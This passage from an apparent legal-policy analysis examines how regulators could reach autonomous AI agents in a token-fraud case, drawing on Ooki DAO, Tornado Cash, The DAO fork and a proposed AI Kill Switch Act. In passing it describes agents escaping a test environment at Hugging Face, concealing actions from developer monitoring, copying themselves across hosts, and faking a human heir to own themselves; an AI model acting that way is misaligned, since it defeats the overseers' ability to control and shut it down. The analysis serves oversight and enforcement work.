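The CFTC has already sued a defendant, Ooki DAO, that had no office, postal address or legal representative. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use tokens to vote on how to run shared software. It offered a type of trading on Ethereum that only registered exchanges may provide. A company had run the service until August 2021, when its founders transferred control to the DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the service beyond regulators' reach.

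In September 2022 the CFTC submitted its complaint through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. On 3 October the federal judge, Orrick (2022), accepted this as valid service. He later ordered the CFTC to also serve the former founders in person, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Ordered to Serve Former Founders Ooki DAO Case*.

Four outside groups objected that Ooki was a technology and not an organisation. They argued that suing it made as much sense as suing "the internet", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023). The judge disagreed, because the token holders controlled the software just as the company had before them. He treated Ooki as an unincorporated association, which in California means two or more people joined for a common lawful purpose.

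Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, and on 8 June 2023, 259 days after the CFTC had given notice, the US District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a penalty of $643,542 by default (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). The court also ordered the removal of Ooki's website, reasoning that this might be the only way to give the ban on its trading any effect. According to the CFTC (2023), the removal requirement covered web hosts and domain registrars too.

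The case shows that a missing address is manageable when people are behind the software. A court could similarly let the CFTC contact a hidden operator through the agent's own accounts. The judge also readily found jurisdiction, since Ooki had American users, and its founders and token holders had acted for it while in the United States.

None of this reasoning works well for an orphaned agent, because it is not a group of two or more people and nobody controls it. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that the judge in the Ooki case relied on a California rule that allows papers to be delivered to a member of an association when it has no representative to receive them. An orphaned agent has no members. Ooki also never defended itself, so the case is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

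### Sanctions against code

Tornado Cash is a mixer like Bitcoin Fog, except that programs on the Ethereum blockchain do the mixing. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it, making it illegal for Americans to use.

Six users sued and won on appeal. According to the opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers permanently gave up control of at least 20 of the programs in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and nobody could change or remove them afterwards. The sanctions law lets OFAC block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that a program nobody can own is not property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the appeal court rejected a lower court's comparison of the programs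 to vending machines because a vending machine has an owner.

In a passage quoted by the writer Molly White, the court observed that the hackers, too, could still retrieve their assets despite the sanctions, because the programs remained open to everyone.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. But it kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, under sanctions (OFAC, 2025). Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a jury convicted Storm, another developer, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions, and prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those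 charges.

An AI agent would probably be an easier target for sanctions than Tornado Cash's programs were. A court would probably treat the coins in its wallet as property, because whoever has the key can spend them, and the server it runs on also has an owner. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the ruling would not protect services whose organisers keep some control. Sanctions could therefore work against the hidden operator abroad, at least by stopping exchanges and cloud companies from dealing with his agent. They would not apply to the orphaned agent from Ohio, because no foreign person has an interest in its money.

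### Changing the ledger

In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The program's rules delayed any withdrawal for several weeks, so Ethereum's developers had time to write new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could claim refunds.

Most of the network adopted the new software on 20 July, in what programmers call a hard fork. No court or regulator had ordered it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

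Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show how hard it is to halt a single program on a blockchain. People can override the blockchain's record if enough of them agree, but authorities can hardly count on this. The DAO held a large share of all ether, so many in the community had a stake in the outcome. Thousands of computer operators would not rewrite the ledger for 400 people who lost money on a small token.

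### Who could switch the agent off?

The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would create a federal shutdown power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

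The draft text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system or cut off a single account. The Department of Homeland Security could order it to do so after a "covered incident".

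The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

In the token case, the bill would be most useful against the escaped agent. A covered incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A literal reading of that definition includes a $30,000 fraud, although the order would have to be proportionate. The small trading firm is not a covered company, but the developer of its model might be, and that developer could cut off the firm's account.

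The hidden operator's agent is doing what he wants, and the damage is far below the bill's $100 million threshold for unintended harm, so an order would need another ground, such as the agent concealing its actions from the developer's monitoring. The orphaned agent falls in between, because its owner wanted profits but didn't say how to make them. If any of the three agents ran on an open-weight model, the model's developer would have nothing to switch off.

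The bill might not even cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which was publicly explained two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". An unreleased prototype also might not count as a system that the company offers to others.

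A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That threshold is far too high to cover a rumour about a token.

Cloud companies and inference providers need no new law to close an account used for fraud. Their terms of service normally allow it, and a court can order them to act even when nobody knows who the customer is. In *Fornix Holdings LLC v. Unknown*, a court ordered the registrar Namecheap to disable three of a website's domain names and Cloudflare to suspend its services to them. The injunction that followed in December 2022 also covered a fourth name. An agent can likewise move to a new supplier, so the CFTC would need a quick way to add suppliers to an order.

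A supplier can also cut off the wrong customer. If it acts on every complaint, competitors can get honest agents shut down. If an agent is using someone else's account, shutting it down cuts off an innocent customer. Pausing an account for a day while the customer responds would limit the harm.

### Inheriting an agent

Ordinary inheritance law gives an executor the right to a dead owner's agent but not the means to find or control it. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard for 2035 tries to provide those means. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a register of deaths records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it in time, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a shared trust.

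Hu and Fangting then identify weaknesses in their own proposal. Somebody could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over a living owner's agents. Worse, a rule that transfers a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a reason to want the owner dead. An agent might also acquire a false human identity and name it as the heir, so that the agent would own itself while the records looked perfect. Each remedy requires another official to check something, and the blockchain's designers wanted to avoid depending on officials.

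Hu and Fangting also draw on animal law. Many places punish people who abandon pets, and a similar rule could require owners to arrange for an agent's shutdown before they die. Under the old rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it, a person who regained control of an orphaned agent could keep it as a reward. That would attract volunteers, but the $50,000 would go to the captor instead of the 400 buyers.

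A simpler approach would be to require yearly renewal of customer accounts, as with a register of agents. Cloud companies and model providers would pause an agent unless a person confirmed each year that it should keep running, so this approach would not need a register of deaths.

### Ranking the gaps

The table ranks the gaps by how soon they are likely to appear. Gaps that have already appeared with AI agents come first, followed by those that have appeared only with human defendants. Within each group, gaps that could appear without agents gaining new abilities rank higher, and any remaining ties go to the gaps for which existing law offers the weakest substitute.

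| Rank | Gap | Has it appeared? | Does it need abilities agents lack? | Does existing law offer a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticing the agent | Yes, repeatedly in 2026 | No | Hardly; reporting duties begin only when the developer knows |
| 2 | Linking it to an operator | Yes | No | Partly; subpoenas work if a company has records |
| 3 | Proving what a person intended or knew | Partly; cases against OpenAI are pending | No | Partly; some duties do not depend on intent |
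| 4 | Freezing money in a private wallet | Only with human defendants | No | Partly; exchanges and stablecoin issuers can act |
| 5 | Reaching an operator abroad | Only with human defendants | No | Often; sanctions and orders to domestic companies |
| 6 | Suing when the owner has died | No known case | Partly; the agent must keep paying its way | Partly; estates and orders to suppliers |
| 7 | Stopping an agent spread across many hosts | No known case | Yes; it must copy itself faster than others remove the copies | Yes; orders to hosts and model providers |

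The ranking of the first two gaps is fairly secure because of the delays at DseWiki and Hugging Face. The third gap's place is less certain because the courts hearing the cases against OpenAI may not require proof of what anyone at the company knew. If so, that gap would narrow quickly in California.

The gap in freezing funds ranks above the gap in reaching operators abroad because a government has a weaker fallback when it can't freeze funds. It can put pressure on a foreign operator for years, as it has with Semenov, but coins with no issuer can move beyond its reach in seconds.

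The sixth gap could suddenly move up the order. An agent with savings like those of Spore.fun's survivor could become the first serious case if its operators died or lost interest. But most neglected agents probably stop running before they become serious cases, as many on Moltbook seem to have done. An agent spread across many hosts could do more harm than any other in the table, but the failure of Spore.fun's offspring suggests that agents still find it difficult to keep running by copying themselves.

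### The case for putting frozen assets first

A financial regulator could reasonably object that freezing should rank first. In the token case, the victims raise the alarm within days and the blockchain shows where the money is, so the CFTC can identify the wallet to freeze before it knows who owns it. A late freeze recovers nothing, whereas a late discovery can still lead to a conviction, as it did with Bitcoin Fog.

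The ranking may also be biased towards gaps in the early stages. A case that fails at attribution never reaches the point where a court tries to freeze an agent's wallet, so a lack of failed freezes is poor evidence that freezing works. The fourth gap may be as common as the second but have had fewer chances to appear.

This argument is convincing for fraud and market manipulation. The CFTC would do well to agree on emergency procedures with stablecoin issuers and exchanges before it has a case, because it could not set them up in time once a case began. The argument is less convincing for agents in general, because there was no wallet to freeze on DseWiki or at Hugging Face. Learning sooner whom to call would have helped those victims most.
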